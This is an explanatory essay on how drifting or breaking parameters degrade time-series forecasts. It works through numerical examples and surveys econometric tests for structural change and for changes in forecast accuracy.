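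Double exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method that keeps updating its estimates of a series' level and slope, provides an independent check on the cubic growth. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* gives the method's error variance as a sum of the squares of terms that increase linearly with the number of steps, so the variance also grows as the cube of the horizon.

Sale and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more information could reduce from randomness that it could not, and they count unknown parameters as reducible uncertainty. A wandering parameter belongs partly in each category, because better estimation can reduce the lag but the later movement behaves like noise in the system itself. When the drift is a steady trend, a forecaster can in principle predict the later movement, but only if they know v.

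The choice of window affects the error due to lag, but not the error from changes after the origin. Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2012), in *Adaptive Forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, studied one-step forecasts of a series made up of a changing mean plus noise, like the one-step increases in the running example. When the forecaster averages over a rolling window, the squared error due to lag grows as the square of the window length if the mean follows a trend, and in proportion to the length if it follows a random walk. The error due to noise shrinks as the window gets longer, so a shorter window reduces lag but increases noise.

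### A parameter that returns to its mean

A random walk can wander arbitrarily far, which is implausible for many parameters. *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?* (Pastor and Stambaugh, 2009) analyzes a case in which the expected return on shares varies over time but tends to revert to a long-run mean. The yearly return corresponds to the one-step increase in the running example, and the expected return to g. Investors never observe the expected return directly, so they are uncertain about both its present value and how it will change.

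A mistake about the current expected return matters less over long horizons than it would under a random walk, because its effect on forecasts of later returns fades. Pastor and Stambaugh's estimates, from 206 years of American data, suggest that about 90% of a deviation in the expected return remains a year later. At that rate, the mistake shifts the forecast of total return by at most ten times its size, however long the horizon, rather than by h times its size over h years, as it would under a random walk.

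Uncertainty about future expected returns adds nothing to the variance of a one-year forecast, but at long horizons it was the largest of the four components that raised the variance. A fifth component, mean reversion, lowered the variance because low returns tend to be followed by higher expected returns. Overall, the variance per year was at least 1.3 times as high at a fifty-year horizon as at a one-year horizon.

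A constant but unknown mean could produce a similar total. If investors estimate such a mean from 206 years of data, the variance per year at a fifty-year horizon is 1 + 50/206, or about 1.24, times what it would be with a known mean. The rise in long-horizon variance alone is therefore weak evidence that the expected return changes over time.

### A break after the origin

Suppose that g jumps by Δ and stays at its new level. If the jump comes s steps after the origin, a forecast for s steps or fewer is unaffected. Beyond that, the error due to the break is

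Δ × (h − s)

A jump of 0.02 in the rate ten steps after the forecast origin causes an error of 0.2 at twenty steps and 0.6 at forty. If the same jump had happened ten steps before the origin, half of the 20-step window would still reflect the old rate, and the error would be 0.01h, or 0.2 at twenty steps and 0.4 at forty. Ten steps later, the window would contain only post-break data and the estimated rate would no longer lag, but this would not correct a forecast issued before the break.

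*Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* notes that the econometricians Clements and Hendry, in listing the problems of economic forecasting, emphasized changes in the distribution or its parameters after the forecast origin. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer questions from the public, also says that the basic cause of "forecast failure" is a shift in the average value of the data after the forecast is made.

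Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, describe a large miss of this kind. In February 2022, when its latest figure for inflation was 5.4%, the Bank of England forecast 5.5% for the first quarter of 2023. The outcome was 10.2%. Other central banks made similar errors. Pesaran and Smith observe that forecasters tend to fail when there are large shocks or structural changes. A very large shock could also have produced this miss without any change in the parameters.

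Forecasters can allow for breaks that have not happened yet. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) built a model that uses the sizes and spacing of past breaks to account for new ones over the forecast horizon. For US Treasury bill rates, the model outperformed methods that ignored breaks, particularly at long horizons, where a break has more time to happen. If the chance of a break is 1% per step, the chance of at least one is 18% over twenty steps and 33% over forty.

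Rare breaks and constant small changes can produce the same MSFE. Suppose g jumps up or down by 0.02 at random, on average once every twenty steps. The variance of its change per step is 0.02²/20, or 0.00002, the same q as for the wandering rate, so the MSFE is the same at every horizon. But the errors of individual forecasts are distributed very differently. With jumps, 36% of one-step forecasts and 14% of twenty-step forecasts have no error from changes in g, while some of the others have very large errors from them.

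### Drift in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, the forecast usually fails before the parameters have had time to move much. The age of the model therefore matters more than drift during the forecast. In Leith's law, the rate of new model error, β, is constant. If a parameter drifts steadily away from its fitted value, β instead grows with the time since the fit. Let β₀ be its value at the origin and let it rise by c per day. For a perfect initial state, the solution is

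E(t) = (β₀/λ)(e^(λt) − 1) + (c/λ²)(e^(λt) − 1 − λt)

With the earlier values of λ = 0.4 per day, a ceiling of 1 and β₀ = 0.05 per day, the horizon was 5.5 days without drift. If β instead rises by 0.001 per day, it doubles in fifty days. For a newly fitted model, drift during the forecast shortens the horizon by only about two hours. When the model is fifty days old, β has reached 0.10 and the horizon is 4.0 days. At a hundred days, the horizon is 3.2 days. Regular refitting would therefore recover nearly all of the loss in this example, whereas for the growing quantity, much of the long-horizon error comes from drift during the forecast, which refitting cannot correct.

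The calculation assumes that λ stays the same and that drift always increases the parameter error. If the original estimate was too high and the true value is rising, the model improves for a while before it gets worse. Drift after the fit can also carry the true parameter across a bifurcation, a value at which the system's behaviour changes in kind. A formula that adds small errors to the old behaviour then no longer applies. Sale and colleagues note that near a bifurcation, parameter uncertainty may leave forecasters unsure whether the system will settle down, oscillate or become chaotic.

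### Parameters that move in cycles

If a parameter rises and falls in a cycle, the bias can change sign as the horizon lengthens. Suppose g varies by 0.01 either side of its average over a 40-step cycle and is at its peak at the origin. The 20-step window then covers the rising half of the cycle, when g averages close to its long-run mean, so the forecaster predicts roughly average growth.

For the next ten steps growth is above average, and the outcome at h = 10 is 0.054 above the forecast. Growth then stays below average for about twenty steps. At h = 20 the outcome is 0.020 below the forecast, and at h = 30 it is 0.084 below. These errors all change sign when the origin is at the bottom of the cycle. The signed errors therefore average almost zero over many origins, although most individual forecasts are biased.

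Inflation forecasts have shown a similar reversal across forecast dates. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compared two-quarter-ahead forecasts of American inflation with the outcomes. Both the Federal Reserve and a survey of professional forecasters predicted too little inflation between 1970 and 1980, then too much for two decades. Averaging the errors over the whole period would hide much of the bias in each part. The reversal doesn't show that any parameter moved in a cycle, because the unforecastable oil prices of the 1970s, which Rossi points to, could have pushed inflation above the forecasts without any change in the forecasters' models.

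### Why forecast intervals become too narrow

A forecast interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%. In the running example with constant g, the 95% interval extends 1.96 typical errors either side of the forecast. If g drifts and the forecaster still uses this formula, the interval contains the outcome less often than it should:

| Horizon h | Actual coverage, g rising steadily | Actual coverage, g wandering |
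|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 94% |
| 5 | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 88% | 89% |
| 20 | 76% | 83% |
| 40 | 41% | 73% |

When the rate follows a steady trend, the forecast interval is off-centre as well as too narrow, and most misses fall on the same side. When the rate wanders, the interval is correctly centred on average, but outcomes are more spread out than the formula implies. In both cases the interval looks fine one step ahead.

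A steady drift of 0.001 per step is hard to see in the residuals because it raises the measured scatter of the increases inside a 20-step window only from 0.0500 to about 0.0503. Farmer and Lafond cite earlier studies in which forecast intervals based on residuals were too narrow, and note that the classical formula for a common family of time-series models ignores uncertainty in the estimated parameters. In the running example, that omission lowers coverage at forty steps to 74% even when g is constant, and to 14% when g rises steadily.

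The noise level, σ, is also a parameter. If it rises, forecast intervals based on the old value are too narrow at every horizon, even one step ahead, though the rise does not bias the forecast itself. Rossi notes that much of the macroeconomic literature assumes constant volatility, and that models with this assumption may give poor probability forecasts when volatility changes.

One remedy is to build prediction intervals that allow for a wider range of behaviour. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) allowed the mean growth rate to drift when constructing intervals for long-run averages, such as average growth over several decades. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested their methods and some simpler models on annual data from many countries, at horizons of up to fifty years. For growth in income per head,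 inflation and labour productivity, several of the models produced 68% intervals that contained about 68% of outcomes in the median country. Coverage varied considerably between countries, so the median result gives little assurance about any single country.

Some practitioners seem to widen their intervals without a formula. Pastor and Stambaugh inferred from eight years of surveys that the typical chief financial officer believes the annualized variance of ten-year stock returns is at least twice the one-year variance. The surveys do not show how much of this difference comes from expected changes in the average return.

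### The size of the drift

These formulas give the error for a given v or q, but not the size of v or q in any real system. The error is very sensitive to these values. If v in the running example were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, drift would raise the typical error at forty steps by 2.4% instead of 141%.

Estimating v from the same short window and correcting for it makes the forecast worse. A straight line fitted to 20 one-step increases gives v with a standard error of 0.0019, almost twice the true value of 0.001. Extrapolating this trend would remove the bias of 0.40 at twenty steps, but the uncertainty in the slope would add a typical random error of 0.78, raising the total typical error from 0.51 to 0.84. The correction increases the error at every horizon because the bias it removes and the error it adds are both proportional to h(W + h)/2. The standard error falls to half of v after about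 fifty steps of steady drift.

The variance q of a wandering parameter is also hard to measure, because its effects appear mainly in slow movements and a short record contains few of them. Müller and Watson warn in *Low-Frequency Econometrics* that economic series of typical length contain only limited information about long-run variation. Pastor and Stambaugh remained uncertain about the parameters that govern the expected return even with two centuries of stock returns.

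## Tests for change in the parameters

Before measuring how fast a parameter drifts, an analyst can test whether the data are compatible with constant parameters. The tests share the null hypothesis that the coefficients stayed the same throughout the sample. A test's size is the probability that it rejects this hypothesis when the hypothesis is true (a false alarm), and analysts usually aim for 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when the coefficients did change. The tests differ mainly in how much the analyst must assume about the change. In the running example, a test for change in g is a test for change in the mean of the one-step increases.

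### One break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow's test of 1960 requires the analyst to name the date of the break in advance. The analyst fits the model to all n observations and adds up the squared residuals, which gives SSR_all. Fitting it separately to the observations before and after the date gives SSR₁ and SSR₂. If the model has k coefficients, the test statistic is

F = [(SSR_all − SSR₁ − SSR₂) / k] / [(SSR₁ + SSR₂) / (n − 2k)]

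The numerator of F is the reduction in the sum of squared residuals from fitting the two periods separately, per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the noise variance. Suppose a quantity grows by 1, 3, 2 and 2% in four steps and by 5, 4, 6 and 5% in the next four. The averages are 2% and 5%, and each period has a sum of squared residuals of 2. Fitting a single average of 3.5% to all eight steps gives a sum of 22. With k = 1 coefficient per period and n = 8 observations, F is (22 − 4)/(4/6) = 27, far above the 5% critical value of 5.99.

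The running example has much more noise. If g jumps by 0.02 halfway through a 40-step record, a Chow test at the correct date detects it only 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take a record of about 200 steps.

The test is weaker when it assumes the wrong break date. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, simulated 200 observations of a straight-line relationship whose slope jumped from 1 to 3 at the midpoint. The F statistic was 374 at the correct date, but only 11 when the test was run a quarter of the way through the sample and 18 at three quarters. This break was large enough to detect even at the wrong dates, but a small one would not be.

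Chow also proposed a forecast version of the test, which needs few observations after the break. The analyst fits the model to the first part of the sample and checks whether its prediction errors in the second part are larger than expected. For Zivot's series with a jump in the intercept at the midpoint, the test statistic was 9.1 when the prediction period began at the break. It was only 1.1 when the prediction period covered the last 25 observations, because the model was then also fitted to 75 observations from after the break.

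The analyst must also choose the break date without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock, which economists associate with a slowdown because they saw one follow it. Anyone who picks 1974 for that reason has already looked at the data, so the usual critical values no longer apply.

### One break at an unknown date

Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that analysts calculate F for every possible date and take the largest value. The largest of many statistics is likely to be high by chance, so it needs a higher critical value, which Donald Andrews worked out in 1993. The more dates the search includes, the higher the critical value. These are the 5% values for one coefficient from Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, a correction to the original article:

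| Dates searched | 5% critical value |
|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 |
| Middle 10% of the sample | 5.65 |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

The first value approximates the standard 3.84 by simulation. An analyst who searched the middle 70% of a long series but used 3.84 would find a "break" about 40% of the time when the mean was constant. The search leaves out the ends because a separate fit to a few observations is unreliable. The manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, which runs the test, repeats Andrews's recommendation to leave out 15% at each end if the researcher has no better information.

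These critical values hold for large samples and can mislead in smaller ones. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested a seven-coefficient model of quarterly American GDP. The statistic was 27, with a large-sample p-value of 0.008. Hansen then simulated many data sets without a break, keeping the recorded predictors and the scale of the residuals, and computed the statistic for each. The p-value from these simulations was 0.106, so the evidence for a break was no longer significant.

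The date with the largest F is also an estimate of when the break happened, but it can be very uncertain. For the GDP model, the estimate was the last quarter of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gave an interval from 1981 to 2011.

### Several breaks

A search for a single break can miss two breaks that cancel, as when a growth rate rises and later returns to its old level. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method allows for several breaks and chooses the dates that minimise the total squared residuals. Trying every set of dates is slow, since 100 observations allow more than 75 million choices of five dates. But they form only 5,050 possible unbroken segments, so the method calculates the squared residuals of each segment once. It then finds the best way to divide the first t observations with one break, for every t, and uses those results to find the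 best divisions with two breaks, then three, and so on.

Adding breaks always improves the fit, so the analyst also needs a test for their number. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) recommends starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit (five is usually enough). This test has almost as much power as one that assumes the correct number of breaks. If it rejects the hypothesis of no breaks, sequential tests check whether adding a break to one of the existing segments improves the fit by more than chance would. Starting with the sequential tests is risky because they can stop too early.

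### Cumulative sums of prediction errors

Brown, Durbin and Evans proposed a test in 1975 that needs no assumption about the number or dates of breaks. It is known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", and works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the first few observations, just enough to estimate its coefficients, and predict the next observation.
2. Divide the prediction error by its standard error, apart from the noise level. The result is a recursive residual.
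3. Add the new observation to the fit, predict the one after it, and continue to the end of the sample.
4. Divide the recursive residuals by the estimated noise level and plot their running total.

In the running example, each prediction is the average of all earlier increases. Dufour (1982) notes that if the coefficients are stable, the recursive residuals have mean zero and the same variance throughout. They are also uncorrelated, so their running total wanders like a random walk. After a change in the mean, most errors have the same sign and the total moves steadily away from zero. If there are m recursive residuals in all, the 5% boundaries after j of them, as Estima, a maker of econometric software, programs them, are

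± 0.948 √m (1 + 2j/m)

If g rises by 0.001 per step, the expected total after 40 increases is about 8, well inside the boundary of 17.8. After 100 increases it is about 50, which exceeds the boundary of 28.3.

CUSUM mainly detects changes in the intercept and can miss changes in a slope. If the slope on a predictor with mean zero increases, the model predicts too little when the predictor is positive and too much when it is negative, so the errors cancel when added. *Detecting Parameter Instabilities in Functional Concurrent Linear Regression* (2026) gives a remedy for data in which each observation is a whole curve. It multiplies each residual by the predictor's deviation from its mean before adding, so that errors from a changed slope no longer cancel. The framework allows for gradual change as well as breaks. A test related to CUSUM adds up squared residuals to detect changes in the noise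 variance.

### Gradual change

Jukka Nyblom's test of 1989 has an alternative closer to parameter drift, in which each coefficient follows a random walk. The null hypothesis is that the variance of its steps, q in the wandering-rate example, is zero. For a mean, the analyst subtracts the full-sample average from every observation and forms the running total S(t) of the residuals. With s² as the average squared residual, the statistic is

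L = [S(1)² + S(2)² + … + S(n)²] / (n² s²)

The running total S(t) always ends at zero. If the mean has changed, the early residuals tend to share one sign and the late ones the other, so S(t) moves far from zero in between and L is large. The 5% critical value is 0.470. L averages about 0.17 when g is constant. If g rises by 0.001 per step, L averages about 0.36 after 40 steps, still below the critical value, and 2.6 after 100. Hansen's 1992 article extends the test to each coefficient separately and to the noise variance. The test needs only one fit to the full sample, but it does not show when the change happened.

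Zivot ran several tests on the same five simulated series. In the last series, the slope followed a random walk and had no single break.

| Simulated change | Chow F at midpoint | Largest F (estimated date) | Nyblom statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 2.9 (142) | 0.33 |
| Intercept jumps at 100 | 377 | 377 (101) | 13.1 |
| Slope jumps at 100 | 374 | 374 (101) | 14.1 |
| Noise halves at 100 | 1.1 | 2.4 (142) | 0.35 |
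| Slope wanders | 80 | 113 (77) | 9.8 |
| *5% critical value* | *3.0* | *5.9* | *0.75* |

The break tests reject strongly for the wandering slope and date a break at observation 77, although nothing special happened then. The Nyblom test likewise rejects for both sudden jumps. The changes in these series were very large, so the table shows which kinds of change each test can detect, but not how often it would detect small ones.

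Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Optimally Testing General Breaking Processes in Linear Time Series Models*, proved a general version of this result. They considered many kinds of persistent change, including frequent small steps, occasional large ones, clusters of breaks and smooth transitions. In large samples with normally distributed noise, the best test for any one of these has the same power against all the others, and power depends only on the average size of the changes. Their theory does not cover a series that has only one break however long the series is, but in their calculations for that case, their test had almost as much power as tests built for a single break.

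The running example shows why a rejection does not reveal the form of the change. If g rises by 0.001 per step for 40 steps, its average in the second half is 0.02 higher than in the first. A jump of 0.02 at the midpoint produces the same difference, and the Chow test at that point has about 23% power in either case. The distinction matters to a forecaster because a rolling window soon recovers from a jump but always lags behind steady drift. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, call the result comforting for researchers choosing a test, but note that forecasts still depend on how the model represents the change.

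Elliott and Müller also devised a test that is simple to compute. For a single mean, the analyst divides the residuals by the noise level to get U(t), then forms a new series that starts at U(1) and continues as

w(t) = r w(t−1) + U(t) − U(t−1), with r = 1 − 10/n

The next step is to regress w(t) on rᵗ, multiply the remaining sum of squares by r and subtract the sum of all U(t)². A result below −8.36 rejects constancy at the 5% level. With 100 observations, the false alarm rate was 5.5–6.5%. The other tests needed 15–30% more data to reach the same power against changes of the kind the theory covers, except when these were very small.

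Casini and Perron are more critical, citing later work in which the test gained little for small breaks and lost power severely as the breaks grew. A test that does not model the breaks can lose power in this way because a large break inflates its estimate of the noise. The test is therefore better suited to slow, modest drift than to a series that may contain large jumps.

Some recent methods start by estimating the coefficient's path over time. In *Time-Varying Parameter Regressions with Stationary Persistent Data*, Hu, Kasparis and Wang (2025) fit short straight lines to the path. The slopes of these lines estimate the coefficient's rate of change, and are used to test whether it is constant. Their theory allows for predictors whose fluctuations die out very slowly. *Testing for Smooth Structural Change in Cointegrated Systems* (2026) proposes two tests for series that wander individually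 but keep a stable relationship with one another. One test had a false-alarm rate close to 5% at moderate sample sizes. The other, which uses an estimated path, gave too many false alarms at every sample size reported, because errors in the path carried over into the test.

### Plots of rolling estimates

Many analysts re-estimate the model over a rolling window and plot each estimate with a band of about two standard errors above and below it. In the running example, the 20-step estimate of g has a standard error of 0.011, so the 95% band extends 0.022 each way. A record of 100 increases gives 81 such estimates. If g rises by 0.001 per step, the plotted line climbs by about 0.08 from start to end, which is easy to see.

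Rolling estimates can also appear to drift when g is constant. Neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 observations, so their estimates have a correlation of 0.95 and the plotted line moves in long, smooth swings even though the shocks are independent. A single shock of 0.15 raises the estimate by 0.0075 for twenty steps, and the rise and later fall can look like two structural breaks.

The bands do not solve this problem because each has 95% coverage only at its own date. The 81 windows include just five that do not overlap. If g is constant, the chance that at least one band misses it is 23% for those five and roughly 60% for all 81. Comparing the bands at the line's highest and lowest points is a search over dates, like Quandt's, and needs a similarly strict threshold. A useful check is to simulate several series with a constant g and the same noise, and plot their rolling estimates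 beside the real ones.

In Hansen's 1992 article, the estimated coefficient linking one year's growth in American output to the next was −0.12 for 1889–1929, 0.60 for 1930–1947 and 0.05 for 1948–1987. Despite these differences, the Nyblom-type test did not reject a constant coefficient. Either the differences were due to chance or the test lacked the power to detect a real change.

### Low power

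Hansen checked the test's power by simulating series in which the coefficient changed by as much as the estimates suggested. At the 10% level, the test detected the change only 30% of the time. When the noise variance also changed, as it seemed to have done in the real data, the test detected the change only 11% of the time, barely above the rate of false alarms. Hansen concluded that the data were not enough to tell whether the coefficient had been stable. Failing to reject constancy is therefore weak evidence that a parameter is constant.

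The steady drift in the running example is just as hard to detect in a short record. The table gives the power of two tests at the 5% level. The trend test fits a straight line to the increases and is about the best available to someone who already knows that the drift is steady.

| Steps of data | Total rise in g | Power of trend test | Power of Chow test at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 8% | 7% |
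| 40 | 0.04 | 30% | 23% |
| 60 | 0.06 | 75% | 61% |
| 80 | 0.08 | 98% | 93% |

With 40 steps of data, even the trend test misses this drift 70% of the time, although the drift raises the typical error of a 40-step forecast by 141%. The added error grows with the forecast horizon, but the test's power depends only on the data already collected. Partly for this reason, some researchers prefer to test the forecast errors directly.

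Power is also low for changes near the end of the sample, which matters most to a forecaster. Suppose g jumped by 0.02 ten steps before the end of a 100-step record. A Chow test at the correct date would detect the jump 22% of the time, compared with 51% if it had happened at the midpoint. A Quandt-Andrews search with the usual 15% trimming would exclude the correct date.

In 2003, Andrews proposed a test for parameter changes in the last few observations. It calculates a statistic from the final m residuals and compares it with the same statistic for every earlier stretch of m observations. In a 2012 lecture, Hansen applied this test to the last twelve quarters of GDP forecasting models at eight horizons and saw no evidence of a recent change. Only the three-quarter horizon gave a p-value below 0.05, and that p-value rose from 0.02 to 0.29 in a version of the test that allows for correlated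 errors.

### False alarms

A change in the noise variance can be mistaken for a change in the coefficients. The Chow test pools the noise from both periods, which can make its rejection rate wrong when the periods differ in length. If g is constant over 100 steps but the noise doubles for the last 20, a Chow test at the point where the noise changes rejects about 18% of the time instead of 5%, because the average of the short, noisy period is less reliable than the pooled variance implies. If the noise halves instead, the test rejects only 0.4% of the time, so it would also miss most real changes. The test gave no false alarm on Zivot's series with halved noise, but the two periods there were equally long, which largely removes the problem.

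Estimating the variance separately for each period corrects the test when the date of the possible change is known. When the date is unknown, Casini and Perron recommend methods that let the coefficients and the variance change at different times. *Detecting multiple change points in linear models with heteroscedasticity* (2025) develops a method for finding several coefficient changes when the noise variance also changes, and compares it with earlier tests in simulations. Strong correlation between successive errors also causes false alarms. Casini and Perron warn that tests can also reject when two series wander independently, with no stable relationship that could break.

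A missing variable can make a constant coefficient appear to drift. Suppose growth rises by 0.01 for every degree of warming and the temperature rises by two degrees during the record. If the model omits temperature, the estimate of g will rise by 0.02, although the effect of each degree is constant. Adding temperature to the model removes the apparent drift, but long-range forecasts then need a forecast of temperature too.

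Unmodeled nonlinearity can also make a model fail a stability test when the true parameters are fixed. For example, a population may grow by 5% per step when small but more slowly as it approaches the capacity of its habitat. As it rises from 10% to 90% of capacity, which takes about 88 steps, its growth rate falls from 4.5% to 0.5%. A model with a constant growth rate would fail the test, even though the 5% rate and the capacity don't change. A forecaster who treated the decline as steady drift and extrapolated it would soon predict a shrinking population, but the population would level off.

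Hansen's 1992 article therefore treats a rejection as a sign that the model is wrong in some way, and suggests looking for an omitted variable or an interaction between predictors before allowing the coefficients to vary. But if an analyst tries many models until one passes the stability test, the pass is no longer good evidence that the model's parameters are constant.

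## Tests for change in forecast accuracy

A model's users care most about whether its forecasts have become less accurate, which tests on its coefficients do not directly measure. Rossi argues that a change in the parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecast performance. On this view, anyone interested in the forecasts should test the forecast errors instead of the coefficients.

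### Changing parameters and changing accuracy

Rossi's simplest examples use a quantity y that depends on the previous value of a predictor x:

y(t+1) = β(t+1) x(t) + noise

The predictor averages zero, and the forecaster ignores it and always forecasts zero. If the noise has variance σ² and the predictor has variance s², the expected squared error one step ahead is

σ² + β²s²

If σ² = 3, β = 1 and s² = 1, the expected squared error σ² + β²s² is 4. If β then doubles while the predictor's standard deviation halves, the second term is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the error is still 4 even though the parameter has changed. If instead β and σ² stay the same and the predictor's variance rises from 1 to 4, the expected squared error rises from 4 to 7. A test for a break in β would correctly find none, even though the forecasts have become less accurate.

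Such an exact cancellation would be a coincidence in practice, but accuracy can also stay constant under drift for a more ordinary reason. In the running example, a forecaster who re-estimates g at every step from the last 20 increases will lag behind a steady drift by the same amount each time. Once the drift has lasted longer than the window, the MSFE at twenty steps is 0.26 at every origin, compared with 0.10 if g were constant. The forecasts are consistently poor, so a test for change in accuracy has nothing to detect.

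Rossi also reports a reply from the econometrician Francis Diebold, who wrote in 2015 that forecast tests suit forecast evaluation but may lose power for testing a specific feature of the model. A researcher testing whether a parameter is stable may do better with an in-sample test. Smetanina (2018), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, explains that in-sample tests use all the data for both estimation and evaluation, whereas out-of-sample tests must split it, and their results can depend on where the split falls. However, in-sample tests are prone to over-fitting, and models that fit past data closely often forecast poorly.

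A test on squared forecast errors can be much less powerful than a Chow test. Suppose a forecaster has a 40-step record with steady drift, estimates g from the first 20 increases, and predicts the next 20 one step at a time. Drift raises the average squared error by about 17%. A test on the squared errors would detect this roughly 10% of the time, compared with 23% for a Chow test at the midpoint. Squaring discards the signs of the errors, and in a short record the clearest evidence of this drift is that most of the errors are positive. A test on the average signed error has about the same power as the Chow test.

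### The forecast-breakdown test

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as out-of-sample performance that is significantly worse than in-sample performance. For each forecast they calculate a surprise loss:

surprise loss = loss of the forecast − average loss in the estimation window

If the loss is the squared error, this is the squared forecast error minus the average squared residual. With n forecasts, the test statistic is

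t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂

Here σ̂ estimates the standard deviation of the numerator, allowing for correlation between successive losses and for the way the forecaster re-estimates the model. The test rejects at the 5% level if t exceeds 1.645. It is one-sided because an unexpectedly small loss is usually welcome.

A rejection can have several causes. For a linear model, the expected surprise loss increases with any rise in the noise variance and with the square of any change in the coefficients. It is also positive when nothing has changed, because of over-fitting. Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the past residuals as small as possible, so the residuals understate the errors to expect on new data. With k coefficients and a window of m observations, the average gap is about

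2kσ²/m

In the running example, over-fitting adds 0.00025 to the one-step surprise loss, while steady drift adds only 0.00008. With 100 one-step forecasts from a rolling window of 20, over-fitting alone would make the uncorrected test reject about half the time. Giacomini and Rossi therefore subtract an estimate of the over-fitting effect. In their simulations, the corrected test had roughly the right false-alarm rate except when the model was fitted once to only 50 observations.

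The effect of a coefficient change is squared, so halving the change cuts its contribution to a quarter. This makes the breakdown test less sensitive than coefficient tests to small, permanent breaks, but changes in the predictors' behaviour do not distort its results. In one simulation, Giacomini and Rossi held the coefficients constant and used actual US unemployment data as the predictor. Elliott and Müller's test wrongly indicated unstable coefficients every time, but the breakdown test correctly indicated that the forecasts were reliable.

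A breakdown does not always call for a new model, because a rise in the noise alone need not change the best point forecast.

Re-estimating the model generally improves forecasts but hides the change that the test is meant to detect, as Perron and Yamamoto (2018) point out in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*. They recommend fitting the model once for the test and not updating it. In the running example with steady drift, the one-step bias of a model fitted once grows from 0.0105 to 0.11 over 100 steps, whereas the bias of a model refitted at every step stays at 0.0105.

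With a fixed window, the breakdown test is equivalent to a test for a change in the average loss at the date that separates estimation from forecasting. If the loss changes at another date, the test loses power, and a larger change can be harder to detect than a smaller one. Perron and Yamamoto propose tests that search for the date. One looks for a change within the out-of-sample losses for each of many split dates. Another looks for up to five changes in the whole series of losses. In their simulations, only these tests consistently gained power as the size of the change increased, and they did so only when the model was fitted once.

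### Comparing two forecasts over time

Comparing the model with a reference forecast accounts for changes in how hard the quantity is to predict. Let d(t) be the reference's squared error minus the model's, so d is positive when the model does better. The standard Diebold-Mariano test (1995) checks whether d averages zero over the whole record.

This average can be zero even when relative accuracy reverses, for example if the model wins by 1 on each of the first 50 forecasts and loses by 1 on each of the next 50. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that the standard test almost never rejects in large samples when relative accuracy varies in this way but is equal on average.

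The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, proposed, averages d over a shorter window that moves through the record. For k forecasts centred on date t, the statistic is

F(t) = (sum of d over the window) / (σ̂√k)

where σ̂ measures the variability of d, allowing for serial correlation. The test compares the largest absolute value of F(t) with a critical value that accounts for the search over dates. A companion test is designed for a single large reversal at an unknown date.

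Relative accuracy can change even when the model's own accuracy does not. Suppose g falls steadily from 0.04 to −0.04 over 80 steps. The rolling-window model has the same expected one-step error throughout, but the persistence forecast improves as g approaches zero and then gets worse again. The model beats persistence only when g is more than about 0.015 from zero, so it has negative skill for 31 steps in the middle. These differences are tiny compared with the noise, and the fluctuation test would rarely detect them in so few one-step forecasts.

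The analyst has to choose the window length. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024) report in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* that, in earlier simulations, windows of about a tenth of the record distorted the false-alarm rate, while longer ones had less power to detect instability. Martins and Perron (2015) found in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* that the fluctuation test can have low power that does not rise with the size of the change. They suggest applying the ordinary tests for structural breaks to the loss differences.

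A brief, extreme event can defeat both the standard test and the fluctuation test. Suppose that one of T loss differences has a huge value D and the others are negligible. The average is D/T and the estimated standard deviation is about D/√T, so the standard test statistic is

√T × (D/T) / (D/√T) = 1

If the difference in loss between two forecasts is far larger in one period than in all the others, the test statistic stays near 1, below the critical value of 1.96, however large that difference is. Iacone and colleagues found this problem in estimates of current-quarter American GDP. The tests favoured professional forecasters over a naive benchmark only when the Covid-19 period was left out. Iacone and colleagues recommend excluding such episodes from the main comparison and examining them with tests designed for a few observations.

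### Breaks that are too small to matter

After a break, a forecaster can discard the earlier data. This removes the bias from the old parameter values but leaves fewer observations for estimating the new ones. *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting under square error* (Boot and Pick, 2017) gives a test of whether a break is large enough for the post-break data to produce a more accurate h-step forecast than the full record.

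In the running example, suppose g jumps by Δ after a fraction τ of n increases. The average over the full record is wrong by τΔ but has a variance of only σ²/n. The post-break average is unbiased, with a larger variance of σ²/[n(1 − τ)]. The two give equally accurate forecasts when

Δ √[nτ(1 − τ)] / σ = 1

Dropping the old data is justified only if the size of the break, Δ, exceeds one standard error of the estimated difference between the two periods. With 100 increases and a break after the first 15, that threshold is 0.014.

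That calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the date of the break. An estimated date may be too late, which discards useful data, or too early, which includes data from before the break. For a break early in the record, this uncertainty raises the critical size to about three standard errors, or 0.042 in the example. The critical size is smaller for later breaks.

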